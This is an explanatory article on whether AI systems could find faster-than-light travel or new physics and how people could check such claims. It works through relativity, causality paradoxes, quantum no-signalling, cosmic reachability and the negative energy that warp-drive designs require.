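# Could AI systems discover faster-than-light travel or new physics, and how would humans know?

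## The question and the physics it starts from

Faster-than-light travel means getting somewhere sooner than a beam of light could. Physicists know of nothing that does this. In Albert Einstein's theory of relativity, published in two stages in 1905 and 1915, the speed of light in empty space (about 300,000 kilometres per second) is a limit that no object with mass can reach. *Could warp drives ever be possible?* (Hanks, 2026) reports that a growing number of physicists wonder whether a ship might avoid the limit by bending the space around it. A US defence study looked into using dark energy to do this, according to *US Government Reportedly Plotted to Harness Dark Energy* (IBTimes UK, 2026), though scientists regard the concept as highly speculative.

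In 2026, AI systems produced proofs and calculations that specialists had not managed, and some people now expect them to answer the open questions in physics too. Could an AI system find a way to travel faster than light? If it proposed one, could anyone tell whether it was right? Anyone who wanted to build it would need to know that first.

### What known physics covers

In physics, an event is a place together with a time, such as a camera flash in Lisbon at noon. Spacetime is the collection of all events, with three dimensions of space and one of time. Physicists join space and time because people moving relative to one another measure different distances and durations between the same two events, but agree on a particular combination of the two. They also agree on the speed of light.

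Light from the flash spreads in all directions. On a diagram with time running upwards and space running sideways, the spreading light traces a cone with the flash at its tip. An event's light cone contains every event that could reach it, or be reached from it, by a signal travelling no faster than light. An eruption on the Sun at this moment lies outside the light cone of the reader's present. The reader cannot have caused it, and cannot learn of it until its light arrives in about eight minutes. Travelling faster than light means going from one event to another outside the first event's light cone.

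General relativity is Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. Matter and energy curve spacetime, and planets, falling stones and light rays follow the curves, so light cones tilt from place to place. Nobody can overtake a light ray right beside them. But the theory leaves open whether someone could curve a region of spacetime so that a ship inside it arrives ahead of light that travelled around the outside. A warp drive is a proposal of that kind. General relativity has passed every test so far, and engineers use it to correct the clocks on navigation satellites, which gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground.

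Quantum mechanics describes matter at the scale of atoms and smaller. It gives probabilities, so a physicist can calculate what share of a lump of uranium will decay in a year, but not which atom will decay next. The Standard Model, the tested theory of all known particles and every known force except gravity, is built on quantum mechanics. Its matter particles are six kinds of quark, two of which make up protons and neutrons, and six leptons, which include the electron and three very light particles called neutrinos. Photons carry electromagnetism, gluons carry the strong force that holds atomic nuclei together, and W and Z particles carry the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactivity. The Higgs boson, which physicists at the CERN laboratory near Geneva found in 2012, completes the list. Physicists have to measure around nineteen numbers in the theory, mostly masses and the strengths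 of forces, because nobody knows how to derive them.

New physics is any law, particle or force missing from general relativity and the Standard Model, and physicists have good reason to think some exists. Galaxies rotate too fast for the gravity of their visible matter to hold them together. This and several other measurements point to an unseen substance, dark matter, about five times as plentiful as ordinary matter, and no particle in the Standard Model has the right properties to be it. Neutrinos have no mass in the original Standard Model, but since 1998 experimenters have found them changing from one type to another in flight, which requires at least some of them to have mass. Astronomers also found in 1998 that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. They call the cause dark energy. General relativity can accommodate it with one extra constant, but no accepted theory explains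 the constant's value.

Physicists also lack an established theory of quantum gravity, which would make gravity consistent with quantum mechanics. Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* explains that the usual method starts from a fixed spacetime and applies quantum rules to small ripples on it. This works at low energies, but at higher energies the calculation produces infinities that physicists cannot remove. Unlike dark matter, neutrino masses and dark energy, which are measurements that need a theory, quantum gravity already has candidate theories, including string theory and loop quantum gravity. Physicists lack experimental evidence that picks one of them, as a theoretical physicist writing for Science 2.0 points out. All these gaps mean that present theories are incomplete, and hopes of getting around the light-speed limit start from that,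 but none of the gaps is in itself evidence that the limit fails.

### What an AI system of late 2026 is

The AI systems discussed here are language models, which are programs with a very large number of adjustable settings. Their makers tune these settings by having the model predict the next fragment of text across much of what people have written, including physics papers, and then tune them further on tasks whose answers a computer can check. A model becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools, such as a computer on which to run programs, and lets it work in a loop. The model writes out a step, the computer carries it out, and the model receives the result and writes the next step. A run can last for hours or days, and a user can start many copies at once to divide the work or look for one another's mistakes. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with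 the AI revolution*, reports that Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, keeps his agents busy almost 24 hours a day.

Kagan-Kans also describes a test made by Suvrat Raju, of the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru, and his colleagues. They collected 50 research problems that physicists had solved but never published, so that no model could have memorised the answers. Each takes a leading specialist about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, at an average cost of less than three dollars. Its score was initially near 90% because some of the human solutions were wrong. Raju's team discovered this only after giving the model those solutions and asking it to find its own errors.

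On 20 November 2026, the month after Raju's team published the test, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic announced that he and its model, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. 虎嗅网's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026) reports that independent researchers then confirmed the result, though critics complained that the manuscript was rushed and barely readable. It also reports that no AI system has yet led a major discovery in physics.

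### Three kinds of answer

People can check a theorem about primes or the answer to a problem from Raju's collection without observing nature. Answers to other questions in physics have to be checked against nature, so how people could check an AI's answer depends heavily on which kind it is.

An AI system might produce a mathematical proof. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that solved nine open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, two of which had stood for 56 years. The system combined language models with Lean, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Experiments played no part and could not have added anything. Lean can also check proofs too long for a person to read, such as the Riemann proof, which runs to some 17 million lines of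 code according to 凤凰网's *数学已被AI攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026). For faster-than-light travel, a proof might establish that, under general relativity, every warp drive of some precisely defined type needs matter with negative energy. No proof can establish whether the universe obeys general relativity under such extreme conditions.

An AI system might instead produce a calculation within a known theory. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) describes how Andrew Strominger of Harvard and three other physicists got stuck on a conjecture about gluons. They wanted certain amplitudes, which physicists use to work out how likely each outcome of a particle collision is. They did not doubt the theory but could not derive the answer from it. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer, a stronger in-house model proved it after running for 12 hours, and the physicists then spent a week checking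 the calculation by hand and writing it up. One of the four, Alex Lupsasca, calls this the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI. He works for OpenAI, but the result's correctness does not depend on his word, because any specialist can redo the calculation.

Redoing a calculation to check it can be slow. Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT and Claude together drafted a paper on high-energy physics within hours, but people needed weeks to check it. For a warp drive, the calculation might determine how much energy a particular design requires.

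An AI system might instead produce a new theory of nature. Chandrasekaran's *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (2026) proposes a quantum theory of gravity in empty space ("null cone" is another name for a light cone). He takes two events, one later than the other, and the region between the earlier event's future light cone and the later event's past light cone. He then applies quantum rules to what happens on the region's boundary. For one process involving gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, he gets a finite number where the standard expansion gives an infinite one. Chandrasekaran has posts at both Stanford and OpenAI, and he worked on the theory with GPT-6 Astra for months, according to Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026).

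Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, rejects the claim and observes that physics has no counterpart to Lean for sorting good theories from bad. He advocates a rival theory himself. But even if all of Chandrasekaran's mathematics were sound, his theory would still be one candidate among several because, as Xataka notes, it does not yet offer anything that people could measure.

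Einstein used general relativity to calculate a small drift in Mercury's orbit, 43 arcseconds a century, which astronomers had known about for decades but could not explain. He did so without adjusting the theory to fit. He also predicted that starlight passing close to the Sun would bend by twice the Newtonian estimate, which nobody had yet measured. Arthur Eddington, Frank Dyson and their colleagues measured the bending during the solar eclipse of 1919, and later observers with far better instruments have confirmed it many times. A theory in which light speed was no longer a limit would need the same kinds of evidence, and eventually someone would have to send something and measure whether it arrived sooner than light would.

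### Two expectations

People who expect machines to find new physics can agree with people who doubt it on nearly everything above, but they disagree about what is holding physics back.

Progress in physics may be limited by a shortage of thought. If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?* compares transistors, which switch billions of times a second, with brain cells, which fire about a hundred times a second at most. Even if a machine needed a thousand switching operations to do the work of one nerve impulse, it could think 10,000 times faster than a person, and it could also copy itself. This argument is about speed and numbers, not the laws of physics. *What could a superintelligent AI do, and what would be physically impossible* connects the two through the example of Newton's theory of gravity, which had a great deal of evidence behind it until astronomers found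 cases where it failed and Einstein's theory replaced it. An AI far more capable than people might find a similar discrepancy in today's physics and use it to do what people now think impossible. If faster-than-light travel were possible, such a system could affect events outside its own light cone.

The replacement of Newton's theory by Einstein's is a real precedent, but it is less encouraging than it seems. Einstein's theory agrees almost exactly with Newton's wherever astronomers had confirmed Newton's, so whatever replaces relativity will presumably have to reproduce the many experiments in which the light-speed limit has held. Einstein's theory also introduced that limit, since Newton's physics had no speed limit.

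The other expectation is that AI would be held back by the same shortage of facts as physicists. In *AI已顛覆數學界 下一個會是物理學嗎*, a New York Times article reprinted by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, Kenneth Chang and Katrina Miller write that neither people nor the most advanced models can make significant breakthroughs in physics by thinking alone. Theorists already have competing ideas that fit the known results, and they need telescopes, particle accelerators and other experiments to find out which are wrong. The physicist at Science 2.0, who has helped to train models for AI companies, allows that an AI might one day design and run the experiments itself, though it would still need physical instruments. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* describes a further limit, on prediction. In chaotic systems, tiny uncertainties grow until forecasts fail, and no amount of intelligence can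 remove the uncertainty that comes from imperfect measurement. This limit applies even where the laws are fully known, so it bears only indirectly on the search for new ones.

Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* argues that current AI is good at predicting measurements but has not been set up to replace the framework used to explain them. In the nineteenth century, James Clerk Maxwell replaced a patchwork of laws of electricity and magnetism with four equations. These implied waves that nobody had yet detected, which later became the basis of radio. An AI system trained on the measurements of the time might have predicted every one of them without ever finding radio. Different designs might overcome this limit, so it is a weaker barrier than a lack of evidence.

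The history of general relativity gives some support to both expectations. The discrepancy in Mercury's orbit was in astronomers' records for half a century before Einstein explained it, and a quicker mind with the right mathematics might have explained it sooner. But testing his prediction about starlight had to wait for an eclipse. How far a machine could get by thought alone therefore depends a good deal on how many unexplained discrepancies like Mercury's are in the records now.

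The economics writer Noah Smith holds both expectations in Noahpinion's *A conversation with Claude*. He thinks that where data are sparse, neither AI systems nor people will get much further than conjecture. But human scientists look for laws short enough to write down, and nature may also contain patterns too complex for a person to hold in mind, which a machine could find and use. He doubts that the machine could explain them to people. If a faster-than-light drive were discovered this way, people could confirm that it worked by timing it, but perhaps nobody could understand why it worked.

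## Why light speed is a limit, and what breaking it would mean

### The energy needed to go faster

A rocket speeds up because its engine pushes on it, which gives it energy of motion, or kinetic energy. At everyday speeds, kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed, ½mv². Relativity replaces this formula with one that gives nearly the same results at low speeds but different results near the speed of light, c.

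The difference comes from time. A clock on a fast ship runs slow compared with clocks on the ground, by a factor that physicists write as γ (gamma):

γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

At a tenth of light speed γ is only 1.005, but at 0.9c it is 2.29. A ship's momentum is its mass times the distance it covers per second of its own time, which makes it γmv, where Newton had mv. For each small addition to the momentum, the engine has to do work equal to that addition times the ship's current speed. Adding up the work from rest to speed v gives

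kinetic energy = (γ − 1)mc²

When v is small, γ − 1 is approximately v²/2c², and the formula reduces to ½mv². As v approaches c, the quantity under the square root approaches zero and γ grows without bound, so no finite amount of energy can accelerate a ship with mass to the speed of light.

*The Edges of Our Universe* (Toby Ord, 2021) puts the power that humanity controls at about 12 trillion watts. The last column below shows how long all of that power would have to go into a one-tonne ship, assuming no losses and no fuel to carry.

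| Speed | γ | Kinetic energy of one tonne | Time at 12 trillion watts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9c | 2.29 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ joules | 16 weeks |
| 0.99c | 7.09 | 5.5 × 10²⁰ joules | 17 months |
| 0.9999c | 70.7 | 6.3 × 10²¹ joules | 17 years |

Accelerating an object from 0.99c to 0.9999c raises its speed by one per cent and multiplies its kinetic energy by more than eleven. Physicists at CERN use this formula every day. Protons in its largest accelerator travel about 3 metres per second slower than light, and doubling their energy would add only about 2 metres per second.

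The light-speed limit restricts travelers less than it restricts people who stay on Earth. At 0.9999c, a crew could cross 10,000 light-years in about 141 years of their own time, while 10,000 years passed on Earth. But, as Ord notes, the energy of each collision with a grain of interstellar dust grows in proportion to γ.

This argument covers anything with mass that starts below light speed and accelerates. It does not cover a warp drive, in which the ship would not outrun the light beside it, or a tachyon, a hypothetical particle that has always moved faster than light. Nobody has found a tachyon, and an apparent sighting of faster-than-light neutrinos in 2011 turned out to be a measurement error. Some quantum theories contain objects that physicists also call tachyons, but signals in those theories still travel no faster than light, according to *Faster-than-c signals, special relativity,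 and causality* (Liberati, Sonego and Visser, 2001). These tachyons mean that the state the theory treats as empty space is unstable.

Liberati and colleagues also derive the mathematics of relativity without assuming a maximum speed. They assume that space is the same everywhere and in all directions, that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in steady motion, and that observers never disagree about the order of two events at the same place. These assumptions imply that all observers agree on some speed, which experiments show is the speed of light. Nothing in the derivation forbids a faster signal, and the serious objection to such signals concerns how people could use them.

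### A reply that arrives before the question

Observers moving relative to one another disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. Suppose Alice, on Earth, sends a signal at twice the speed of light to a place ten light-years away, where it arrives five years later. Someone travelling in the same direction at more than half the speed of light would measure the signal as arriving before it left. If the signal travelled at or below light speed, an observer would have to move faster than light to see the order reversed, so all observers agree on which came first. Observers can disagree about the order of two events only if light could not get from either one to the other, as is the case for the sending and arrival of a faster-than-light signal.

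A reversed order of events is not a problem by itself. Liberati and colleagues compare it to jet lag, since both come from the way people set their clocks. We can usually tell a cause from its effect without a clock. For example, a broadcast explains the pictures on a million television sets, while the reverse would require implausible coordination among the sets. Reversed order becomes a problem when the receiver can reply by the same means.

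Suppose signals travel at 2c relative to whoever sends them, which is the natural assumption if no observer is special. Bob's ship is moving away from Earth at 0.9c, and Alice sends him a question from Earth in her year 0. It reaches him ten light-years from Earth in her year 5, and he answers at once.

When the question reaches Bob, he and Alice disagree about what time it is on Earth by his speed times the distance, 0.9 × 10, or nine years. By Bob's reckoning it is year −4 there, four years before Alice asks. He also measures the distance to Earth as 4.4 light-years, because distances in a moving system shrink by the factor γ, here 2.29. His reply travels at 2c after a planet receding at 0.9c, so it gains 1.1 light-years a year and takes 4.0 years of his time to arrive. Bob measures Earth's clocks as running slow by the same factor, so only 1.7 years pass there. The reply reaches Alice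 about 2.3 years before she sends the question.

The general case takes a little algebra. If signals travel at a times light speed relative to their sender, Bob recedes at v (as a fraction of light speed), and the question reaches him at distance L in light-years, then the reply arrives in year

L × [2a − v(1 + a²)] / [a(a − v)]

A reply arrives before the original message was sent whenever v, the relative speed of the two parties, exceeds 2a/(1 + a²), where a is the signal's speed and both speeds are measured as multiples of light speed. For signals at 2c the threshold is 0.8c. For signals at 1,000c it is about 600 kilometres per second, roughly three times the speed of the fastest spacecraft so far. For ordinary radio, a = 1 and the threshold is light speed itself, so the problem never arises.

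Alice could decide to ask her question only if no answer has come. If the answer comes, she does not ask, so Bob has nothing to answer. If no answer comes, she asks, and Bob's answer should already have arrived. Einstein worked through a one-way version of the problem in 1907. He found no logical contradiction, but thought it clashed with experience so completely that it ruled out such signals.

A traveller could use the same loop to save time. *FTL travel summary*, an unfinished post on an internet forum, argues from this that no law of physics could allow travel at 2c but not at 3c. Someone with a 2c ship could go back in time and set out again, repeating this until the whole journey took as little time as they liked. The argument holds if the ship's speed is always relative to its starting point, as in Alice and Bob's case, but not otherwise.

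### Why entangled particles carry no message

Quantum mechanics doesn't allow faster-than-light signals, although entanglement can make it seem to. Physicists can entangle two electrons so that if Alice measures the spin of one and Bob measures the spin of the other along the same direction, they always get opposite results, however far apart the electrons are. Measurements on entangled particles can be more strongly correlated than any common cause in their shared past could explain, and experimenters have confirmed this with measurements made outside each other's light cones.

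Alice cannot choose her result, though. If she measures up or down, half of Bob's electrons will be up and half down. If she measures left or right, half of his will be left and half right, but each of these gives up or down with equal probability when Bob measures it as up or down. He counts 50% up in both cases, and also if Alice does nothing. The no-signalling theorem shows that, for every shared state, nothing Alice does to her own particle alone changes the probabilities of any measurement on Bob's. They see the pattern only when they compare their lists, which requires an ordinary message.

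Bob cannot get round this by copying his electron. With a hundred perfect copies, he could test them all for up or down. If they all agreed, he would know that Alice had measured up or down, and if they split evenly, that she had measured left or right. But quantum mechanics is linear, so what a device does to an up electron and to a down electron determines what it does to every combination of the two. A left electron is such a combination, and a device that copies up and down electrons faithfully will not copy it.

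Westmoreland and Schumacher, in *Quantum Entanglement and the Nonexistence of Superluminal Signals*, use this ban on copying to argue against faster-than-light messages of any kind. Their argument relies on teleportation, in which Alice loses the quantum state of a particle and Bob recreates it using an entangled partner and a short ordinary message. If the message traveled faster than light, some observers would find that Bob had the state while Alice still had the original, making two copies. Either quantum mechanics fails for those observers or no such message exists. The argument assumes that quantum mechanics holds for all observers in steady motion, so a theory that drops this assumption can avoid the conclusion.

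*The Foundations of Quantum Information and Feasible Experiments* derives the impossibility of faster-than-light signalling from the linearity of quantum mechanics. It also derives linearity from the impossibility of such signalling, given the usual quantum rules for states and measurements. According to *Superluminal signalling and chaos in nonlinear quantum dynamics* (2024), Nicolas Gisin proved in 1989 that adding nonlinear terms to quantum mechanics would typically allow faster-than-light messages, though the theorem depends on several assumptions. A small nonlinear effect would therefore be a promising place to look for such a signal. Experimenters have looked for nonlinear effects in atoms since 1989 without success.

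Peacock and Hepburn, in *Begging the Signalling Question*, object that most or all of these proofs are circular because they assume that a measurement on Alice's particle acts only on that particle. The objection is fair, so the theorem cannot rule out signalling on mathematical grounds alone. But experiments support the assumption well. Nobody has established a case in which one side's totals depended on what the other side chose to measure, though many tests of entanglement could have shown it.

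### The ways out and their costs

Faster-than-light travel would avoid the paradox if nature had one special frame of reference, a preferred frame, in which every signal moves forward in time. If signals in the example travel at 2c relative to Earth, whoever sends them, Bob's reply takes five years, like the question, and Alice receives it in year 10. Liberati and colleagues confirm that a preferred frame removes the contradiction. A natural candidate is the frame in which the oldest light in the sky looks equally warm in every direction.

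A preferred frame would mean giving up the principle that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in steady motion. Bob would measure his reply leaving at only 1.04c, and could work out from this how fast he was moving through the preferred frame. Nobody has measured such motion using any known force or particle, although modern experiments could detect a variation in light's speed with direction as small as one part in 10¹⁷. A preferred frame could still exist if it affected only some undiscovered signal.

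The signal could also get its special frame from its surroundings. In 1990 Klaus Scharnhorst calculated that light should travel slightly faster than c between two parallel metal plates. Liberati and colleagues accept the effect as real, though its derivation involves approximations, and show that no loop forms because the light moves forward in time in the plates' rest frame. With plates a thousandth of a millimetre apart, the gain is about two parts in 10³², far too small to measure or use.

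In 1992 Stephen Hawking proposed a different way out, the chronology protection conjecture, which is that the laws of physics, probably through quantum effects, always prevent closed timelike curves from forming. These are paths on which a traveller never overtakes light nearby but still ends up in their own past. General relativity permits them. Einstein's equations relate the curvature at each point to the matter there, but do not determine how distant regions connect. Kurt Gödel found a solution full of these curves, which describes a rotating universe unlike ours, and *The quantum physics of chronology protection* (Visser, 2002) lists several more, including wormholes and warp drives.

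A time machine might destroy itself at the moment when light can first complete the loop. A flash of light could go round infinitely many times in no time at all, gaining energy by the same factor on each lap. Its energy would become infinite, and its gravity would presumably wreck the machine. But the light also spreads out as it circulates, and in some designs the spreading outweighs the energy gain. Physicists then found that quantum fluctuations in empty space should build up in a similar way. This seemed to happen in every design until they found exceptions here too. Visser describes a ring of wormholes, none of them close to being a time machine on its own, in which the build-up can be made as small as one likes.

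These calculations use quantum rules for matter but Einstein's theory for gravity. Bernard Kay, Marek Radzikowski and Robert Wald proved that this approximation breaks down at some points on the boundary of any region containing such loops, which is where the conjecture most depends on it. *Closed Timelike Curves, Singularities and Causality* (2021) therefore counts the conjecture as unproven, and *Metric–affine gravity with dynamical chronology protection* (2026) concludes that settling the question requires a complete theory of quantum gravity. If Hawking was right, a single faster-than-light route might be possible, but not a second one that let travellers return before they left.

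The Russian physicist Igor Novikov and others accept the loops but require events around them to be consistent. There is one history, and nobody can change it. If Alice receives an answer, then she does send the question, even if she had decided not to. Perhaps the answer is garbled, or she changes her mind. According to Visser, physicists can derive this rule from a standard principle of mechanics for simple systems, but in complicated cases it is hard to reconcile with free will, because something would always stop Alice from keeping silent, even if she had every means and intention of doing so.

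The rule also permits information that nobody produced. Bob's early reply might contain a mathematical proof, which Alice copies into her question and Bob copies into his reply. This is consistent, but no one ever worked out the proof. Visser mentions a more drastic possibility in which history branches, so that an early reply belongs to a different history from the one in which Alice asked. Branching removes the contradiction, but it means giving up the single past that all the evidence appears to describe.

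### How far anyone could go

Most of what astronomers can see is already too far away to reach, even at the speed of light. According to the standard model of cosmology, the distances between groups of galaxies will eventually double every 12 billion years because the expansion of space is speeding up.

On a map of the universe where galaxies keep their present positions and only the scale changes, a light ray that leaves Earth today crosses one light-year in its first year. Once space has doubled in size, the ray crosses half a light-year of the map each year, and after another doubling, a quarter. Even if the ray travels forever, it crosses a finite distance on the map, which Ord calculates as 16.5 billion light-years. He calls the sphere of that radius the affectable universe, because nothing people do from now on can affect anything outside it.

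The observable universe, which is everything whose light or other signals could have reached Earth by now, has a radius of 46.4 billion light-years on the same map. The reachable region, with a radius of 16.5 billion light-years, takes up (16.5/46.4)³, or about 4.5%, of that volume. Ord estimates that the reachable region holds around 20 billion galaxies, out of some 400 billion in the observable universe. Galaxies whose light has stretched by more than a factor of 2.8 are out of reach. According to *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), these include most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure photograph.

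Galaxies more than 14.4 billion light-years away are receding from us faster than light, but light sent now can still reach the nearest of them. This breaks no physical law, because the space between us and them is expanding and nothing overtakes a light ray beside it.

Real ships would be slower than light. A ship that held a constant fraction of light speed could cover the same fraction of the 16.5 billion light-years, so it could reach an eighth of the volume at half light speed and a thousandth at a tenth of light speed. It would need to keep re-accelerating, because the expansion of the universe gradually slows anything that coasts.

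The same arithmetic works above light speed, if the speed is relative to the galaxies. At 2c the reachable sphere would have a radius of 33 billion light-years and hold 36% of the observable universe. At about 2.8c a ship could get to every galaxy that is now visible. Beyond them there is certainly more. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) cites a lower bound, at 99% confidence, of 251 Hubble volumes for the whole universe. A Hubble volume is the sphere within which galaxies recede more slowly than light, so this comes to about 7.7 times the observable universe. (The forum post gives 251 times the observable universe, evidently by mixing up the two volumes.)

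Faster-than-light travel would also remove one reason to hurry. About three galaxies a year move out of reach, and some writers on the long-term future regard each year of delay as an enormous waste. *FTL travel summary* argues that this worry largely disappears if people can go after those galaxies later. But Ord had already shown that the loss is only about one part in five billion a year. Losing one per cent would take 50 million years, so even below light speed, a delay that made the venture slightly safer would be worth it. Faster-than-light travel would make a large difference only to civilisations that last billions of years. After about 150 billion years, light could cross only about 6 million more light-years of the map, and a civilisation limited to light speed could reach only the 55 or so galaxies that gravity binds together with our own. Ships at 2c would get twice as far. To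 cover the 16.5 billion light-years that light leaving today can cross, they would have to travel at about 2,600c.

All these figures assume that dark energy has a constant density. If its density falls fast enough as space expands, there is no limit on which galaxies can be reached, even without faster-than-light travel. But Ord reports that measurements favour a constant or nearly constant density.

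### The absence of visitors

In the summer of 1950, Enrico Fermi and three other physicists were talking about flying saucers over lunch in Los Alamos. Jones's *Where Is Everybody?* collects the recollections of Fermi's companions. One of them, Edward Teller, remembered Fermi asking how likely it was that within ten years there would be clear evidence of a material object moving faster than light. Teller said one in a million, and Fermi thought ten per cent.

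In 1975, Michael Hart argued that a technologically advanced civilisation could travel between the stars and fill the Galaxy in a few million years. The Galaxy is more than ten billion years old, so the absence of visitors to Earth suggests that nobody else in the Galaxy has tried.

For travel below light speed, the argument weakens with distance. By Ord's figures, light that set out when the universe was 4.1 billion years old has now covered about 15 billion light-years, measured in today's distances, so a civilisation that left then in ships close to light speed could have reached Earth from any of roughly 13 billion galaxies. One that left later could have come only from nearer galaxies. The absence of visitors is no evidence about galaxies beyond that range.

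If ships could travel at any speed, visitors could have come from anywhere in the universe. The whole universe is estimated to have at least 7.7 times the volume of the observable universe, which means at least 3 trillion galaxies. That is about 230 times as many as early, slower travellers could have come from. The same lack of evidence of visitors would then imply a limit about 230 times stricter on how often a galaxy produces a civilisation that visits others.

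The absence of alien visitors can also be evidence for the speed limit. Suppose someone expects 0.02 visiting civilisations on average from the galaxies within reach of ships slower than light. The chance of seeing none is then 98%. If ships have no speed limit, the expected number rises to 4.6, and the chance of seeing none falls to 1%. Someone who had given even odds that such ships were possible should then lower that probability to about 1%. But if the expected number for slower ships is 0.0001, the chance of seeing no visitors is 99.99% with the speed limit and 98% without it, so their absence barely counts against faster travel. Nobody knows the right number, because nobody knows how often life begins or how often it leads to space travel.

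*Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (2021) builds a related model for speeds below light. Its unknowns include the expansion speed and the fraction of civilisations at humanity's stage that go on to expand. Each expanding civilisation occupies a growing sphere of galaxies until it meets another or the accelerating expansion of space stops it. The expansion of space would still stop a civilisation that spread at a fixed speed above that of light, but further out. If its ships had no speed limit, only other civilisations could stop it.

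Visitors might also be here, or on their way, without anyone having noticed. Ord describes how an expanding civilisation could delay visible activity in each galaxy until the light from it could no longer get ahead of the frontier, so astronomers would see nothing until the civilisation arrived. The forum post imagines a civilisation that places tiny monitors everywhere to stop others from building an AI that could threaten it, but otherwise leaves them alone. Astronomers can't rule out either idea by looking at the sky, and both weaken the inference whatever the speed limit is.

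## Warp drives and wormholes: what general relativity allows

### Choosing the spacetime before the matter

For each point of spacetime, Einstein's equations have the form

curvature = (8πG/c⁴) × matter

G is Newton's gravitational constant. "Matter" here means the stress-energy tensor, a table of numbers that lists the energy density, momentum and pressures at the point.

Physicists usually start with matter, such as the mass of the Sun, and solve ten connected differential equations for the spacetime around it. It is much easier to choose the spacetime first, differentiate to get its curvature, and read off the matter it would need. Warp-drive research mostly works this way, as *Novel Realizations of Warp Drive Spacetimes as Solutions of General Relativity* (Buchert and Frackowiak, 2026) explains.

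Any smooth spacetime solves Einstein's equations if we assume it contains whatever matter the equations require. Calling a warp drive a solution of general relativity therefore means little unless something could supply that matter. Le (2026) adds in *Observer-robust energy condition verification for warp drive spacetimes* that even a complete calculation of the matter does not show that a real substance could behave that way, or how it would change over time.

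### Alcubierre's bubble

A physicist specifies a spacetime by its metric, a formula for the separation between neighbouring events. With time in years and distance in light-years, so that light speed is 1, the metric of flat, empty spacetime is

ds² = −dt² + dx² + dy² + dz²

If light can just get from one event to the other, ds² is zero. If something slower can, ds² is negative, and a clock that makes the trip records a time of √(−ds²). Alcubierre (1994), in *The warp drive*, changed one term:

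ds² = −dt² + (dx − v f dt)² + dy² + dz²

Here v is the speed of the ship, which travels along x, and f is the shape function. It equals 1 around the ship and 0 far away, and drops from 1 to 0 across the wall of a bubble. Alcubierre chose

f(r) = [tanh(σ(r + R)) − tanh(σ(r − R))] / [2 tanh(σR)]

where r is the distance from the ship, R is the radius of the bubble, and σ sets how sharply the wall drops. The wall is about 2/σ thick.

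Far from the ship, f is 0 and the metric is flat. At the ship, f is 1 and dx = v dt, so the bracket vanishes and ds² = −dt². A clock on board therefore keeps pace with clocks on Earth at any speed. Setting ds² to zero gives the speed of light rays, which is vf + 1 for a ray heading forward. Beside the ship this speed is v + 1, so the ship never catches the ray and stays inside its own light cone. A ray outside the bubble moves at 1, and the ship overtakes it whenever v is greater than 1.

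The ship is in free fall throughout, so the crew feel no acceleration. If the bubble speeds up at a steady rate for the first half of the trip and slows at the same rate for the second, the trip takes 2√(D/a), where D is the distance and a is the acceleration that people outside would measure. To reach a star ten light-years away in one year, a has to be about 39 times Earth's gravity, and the ship's top speed is 20c.

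In Alcubierre's design, space expands behind the ship and contracts in front of it, which is how popular accounts usually describe a warp drive. José Natário later designed a warp bubble in which volumes do not change, so the expansion and contraction are not what makes the ship move.

The crew of a faster-than-light bubble couldn't steer it or switch it off, because nothing they send can reach the outer part of its front wall. Seen from the ship, a light ray heading forward moves away at 1 − v(1 − f). In a bubble travelling at 2c, this speed falls to zero halfway through the front wall, where f is ½, and the ray gets no further. Barzegar, Buchert and Vigneron (2026), in *General formalism, classification, and demystification of the current warp-drive spacetimes*, credit this point about control to Serguei Krasnikov and to Allen Everett and Thomas Roman. Somebody would have to prepare the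 route in advance, travelling slower than light the first time.

The last step is to read off the matter. Observers who fall freely through the bubble would measure an energy density of

ε = −(c⁴/8πG) × (v²/c²) × (y² + z²)/(4r²) × (df/dr)²

Every factor after the minus sign is positive or zero, so the energy density is never positive. It is zero along the line of travel and most negative in a ring around the middle of the bubble. Doubling the speed makes it four times as negative. The formula has no threshold at light speed, so a bubble moving slower than light also needs negative energy.

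*The unphysical nature of "Warp Drive"* (Pfenning and Ford, 1997) puts the total energy of a warp bubble at roughly −(v²/c²)(c⁴/G) × R²/12Δ, where v is the bubble's speed, R is its radius and Δ is the thickness of its wall. A bubble with a radius of 100 metres and a wall one metre thick, moving at light speed, would need negative energy equivalent to about 0.56 solar masses (the paper's text says a quarter, but its formula gives the larger figure). At 30 kilometres per second, Earth's orbital speed, the same bubble would still need negative energy equivalent to 15% of the Moon's mass.

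Smoother walls make the peak energy density less negative, but it stays below zero. *Quantum-gravity-inspired Alcubierre warp-drive geometries* (2026) calculates a peak of −3.7 × 10³⁷ joules per cubic metre for a 100-metre bubble moving at light speed. This is equivalent to a negative mass density more than a thousand times that of an atomic nucleus in magnitude.

### What physicists assume about matter

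General relativity does not forbid negative energy. Physicists who want to rule it out add an energy condition, an assumption about what matter can be like. For most matter, some observer sees no net flow of energy, only an energy density ρ and a pressure p in each of three directions. Tension counts as negative pressure. The conditions then become simple inequalities in ρ and p.

| Condition | What it requires | Inequality, for each pressure |
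|---|---|---|
| Null | Light never crosses matter that would make parallel rays spread apart | ρ + p ≥ 0 |
| Weak | No observer measures a negative energy density | ρ ≥ 0 and ρ + p ≥ 0 |
| Dominant | The weak condition, and energy never flows faster than light | ρ ≥ 0 and −ρ ≤ p ≤ ρ |

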